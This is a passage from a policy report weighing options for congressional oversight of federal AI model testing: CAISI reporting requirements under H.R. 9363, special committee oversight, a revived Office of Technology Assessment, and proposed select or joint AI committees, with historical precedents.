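| A joint committee on AI | A resolution passed by both chambers, or a statute if it is to place duties on agencies |

A resolution on a chamber's own committees does not go to President Trump, while a statute needs his signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto.

### A CAISI that must report to Congress

H.R. 9363 is the most developed of these proposals, and its unanimous committee vote shows some support for it. The bill would give Congress a yearly chance to question CAISI's leaders. The broader draft that Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June proposed more funding, at $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 through 2029, FedScoop reported.

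The objection is that the required report would contain little of what Congress most needs to know. A future version could require a list of the models tested, the developers that refused, and any instructions to withhold or change findings, with a classified annex where necessary. With that requirement, Congress would have learned of the June instruction without a leak to the press. Developers might object, correctly, that listing refusals makes a voluntary program less voluntary, but the pressure would come from having to explain a refusal publicly rather than from an unrelated power such as export controls. The administration might object more strongly to reporting its own instructions, and it could veto the bill.

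### Wider use of special oversight

The Science Committee could immediately ask CAISI for a confidential briefing every quarter, request the unpublished framework, and have GAO compare CAISI's methods with those of its British counterpart. A committee that follows CAISI continuously should notice a change in the office's reporting line sooner than one that holds an AI hearing twice a year.

This approach depends on the chair's interest, and a chair may not want to embarrass a president of the same party. The committee also cannot turn what it learns into a law on export controls or consumer products, because those bills would go to other committees. To examine the NSA's tests, its members would need staff with the right clearances and probably the Intelligence Committee's cooperation.

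The House could reduce the doubt about "nonmilitary" research when it adopts its rules in January. A simple majority could add a line to Rule X giving the Science Committee special oversight of any federal agency's testing of commercial AI models. The Intelligence and Armed Services committees would have reason to resist. A limited version that covered test methods but not intelligence operations would be easier to pass and would better fit the Science Committee's expertise.

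### Technical advice on the model of the Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to get technical advice that did not come from the executive branch or industry. A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, oversaw it. The office produced about 750 studies before a new Republican majority stopped its funding in 1995. Some had clear effects. In 1983 OTA found little evidence that lie detectors worked for screening employees, and five years later Congress barred most private employers from using them.

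A similar office could help members judge competing claims about AI. When METR and Anthropic describe the same acceleration in different terms, few congressional staff can tell whether the difference matters. The office could read confidential evidence a committee had obtained and explain which claims it supported. It could also have told the Science Committee whether $20 million or $100 million was closer to what CAISI needs, a question Obernolte could not answer at the markup.

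OTA's skeptical studies of President Reagan's missile defense program angered conservatives, and members of both parties complained that its reports, which often took more than a year, came too late. A revived office would face the same objections, and AI changes a great deal in a year. The old law also bars the office from running its own laboratories or test facilities, so reviving it unchanged would not give Congress a way to test models.

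Opponents can add that GAO already does this work. It set up a science and technology team in 2019, and committees regularly give it more work. At the June markup, for example, the Science Committee amended a different bill to require a GAO study of liquid cooling in AI computing centers. Expanding that team would be quicker than starting a new office. But GAO mostly audits existing programs, while OTA was meant to study technology before Congress had a program to audit. A small AI group within GAO, required to answer committees' questions within weeks, might be the most practical compromise. The House and Senate can also fund more technical staff for their committees without a new law.

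### A new committee on AI

In late September 2026, Ben Ray Luján, a New Mexico Democrat, called for a bipartisan Senate select committee because he thought Congress was struggling to keep pace with AI (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). The idea gained attention after the election, when Chris Van Hollen of Maryland challenged Chuck Schumer for majority leader. In a letter to both men, the Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026) proposed a select committee that could "complement the work of our other relevant committees". The Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) described a wider debate among Senate Democrats about how to set limits on AI quickly. Van Hollen responded by proposing a bipartisan joint committee of both chambers and stronger oversight by existing committees.

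In *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI*, the Center for American Progress bases its case for a joint committee on one danger, automated AI research and development, which it considers serious and urgent enough to justify decisive action by Congress. The subject suits a joint committee because a law on it might need to cover chips, company research, federal testing and secret evidence about the speed of progress, and no existing committee handles all of those.

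The proposals differ on whether the new committee should write laws. Hickenlooper's would work alongside the existing committees. Slotkin (2026), a Democratic senator from Michigan, wants a joint committee "with full power to pass laws" and cites how Congress handled nuclear energy in the 1940s. A committee that can only investigate is easier to create because existing committees keep their jurisdiction, but it has to persuade others to act on its findings. The House select committee on global warming, which existed from 2007 to 2011, could not write legislation. It held many hearings, but the Energy and Commerce Committee wrote the main climate bill, and the next majority abolished the select committee.

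The nuclear precedent is mixed. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which had nine members from each chamber and could send bills to both. The law required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". A similar duty would be very useful for AI, because Congress learned about the June order, the framework and the instruction to CAISI largely from the press. But the joint committee became a promoter of the industry it oversaw, and Congress abolished it in 1977. An AI committee with sole control over AI bills would likewise give developers a small group of members to court. Long time limits on membership and a ban on exclusive jurisdiction would reduce that risk, but would sacrifice some of the speed that Slotkin wants.

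The House can create a committee by passing a resolution. It set up its permanent Intelligence Committee this way in 1977 and its Homeland Security Committee in 2005, according to the House of Representatives' manual. In 2023 it used separate resolutions to establish a select committee and a select subcommittee (Hudiburg, 2023, *House Rules Changes Affecting Committee Procedure in the 118th Congress (2023-2024)*). Creating a Senate or joint committee is harder, because opponents in the Senate can block the resolution unless 60 senators vote to end debate. Hickenlooper wrote that Democrats could hold as many as 56 seats, so they would need at least four Republican votes.

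Leaders can also appoint an informal group without a vote, as House leaders did in 2024 with their AI task force. It produced a long report but could not issue subpoenas or approve bills. Nextgov's *House AI Task Force member optimistic Congress will move on group’s recs* (2025) reported that by June 2025 members of both parties were urging Speaker Mike Johnson to create a successor but did not know whether he would.

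Informal oversight can also keep Congress's work out of public view. In 2023 Schumer conducted much of the Senate's work on AI in closed meetings. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) call this a consequential mistake in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* and want the new majority to work in public. A formal committee would help, since Senate rules generally require open hearings unless members vote to close them. It would still have to close some hearings, because test results that show how to attack a hospital network should not be public. The members could at least publish what they had asked for and whether the agencies had supplied it.
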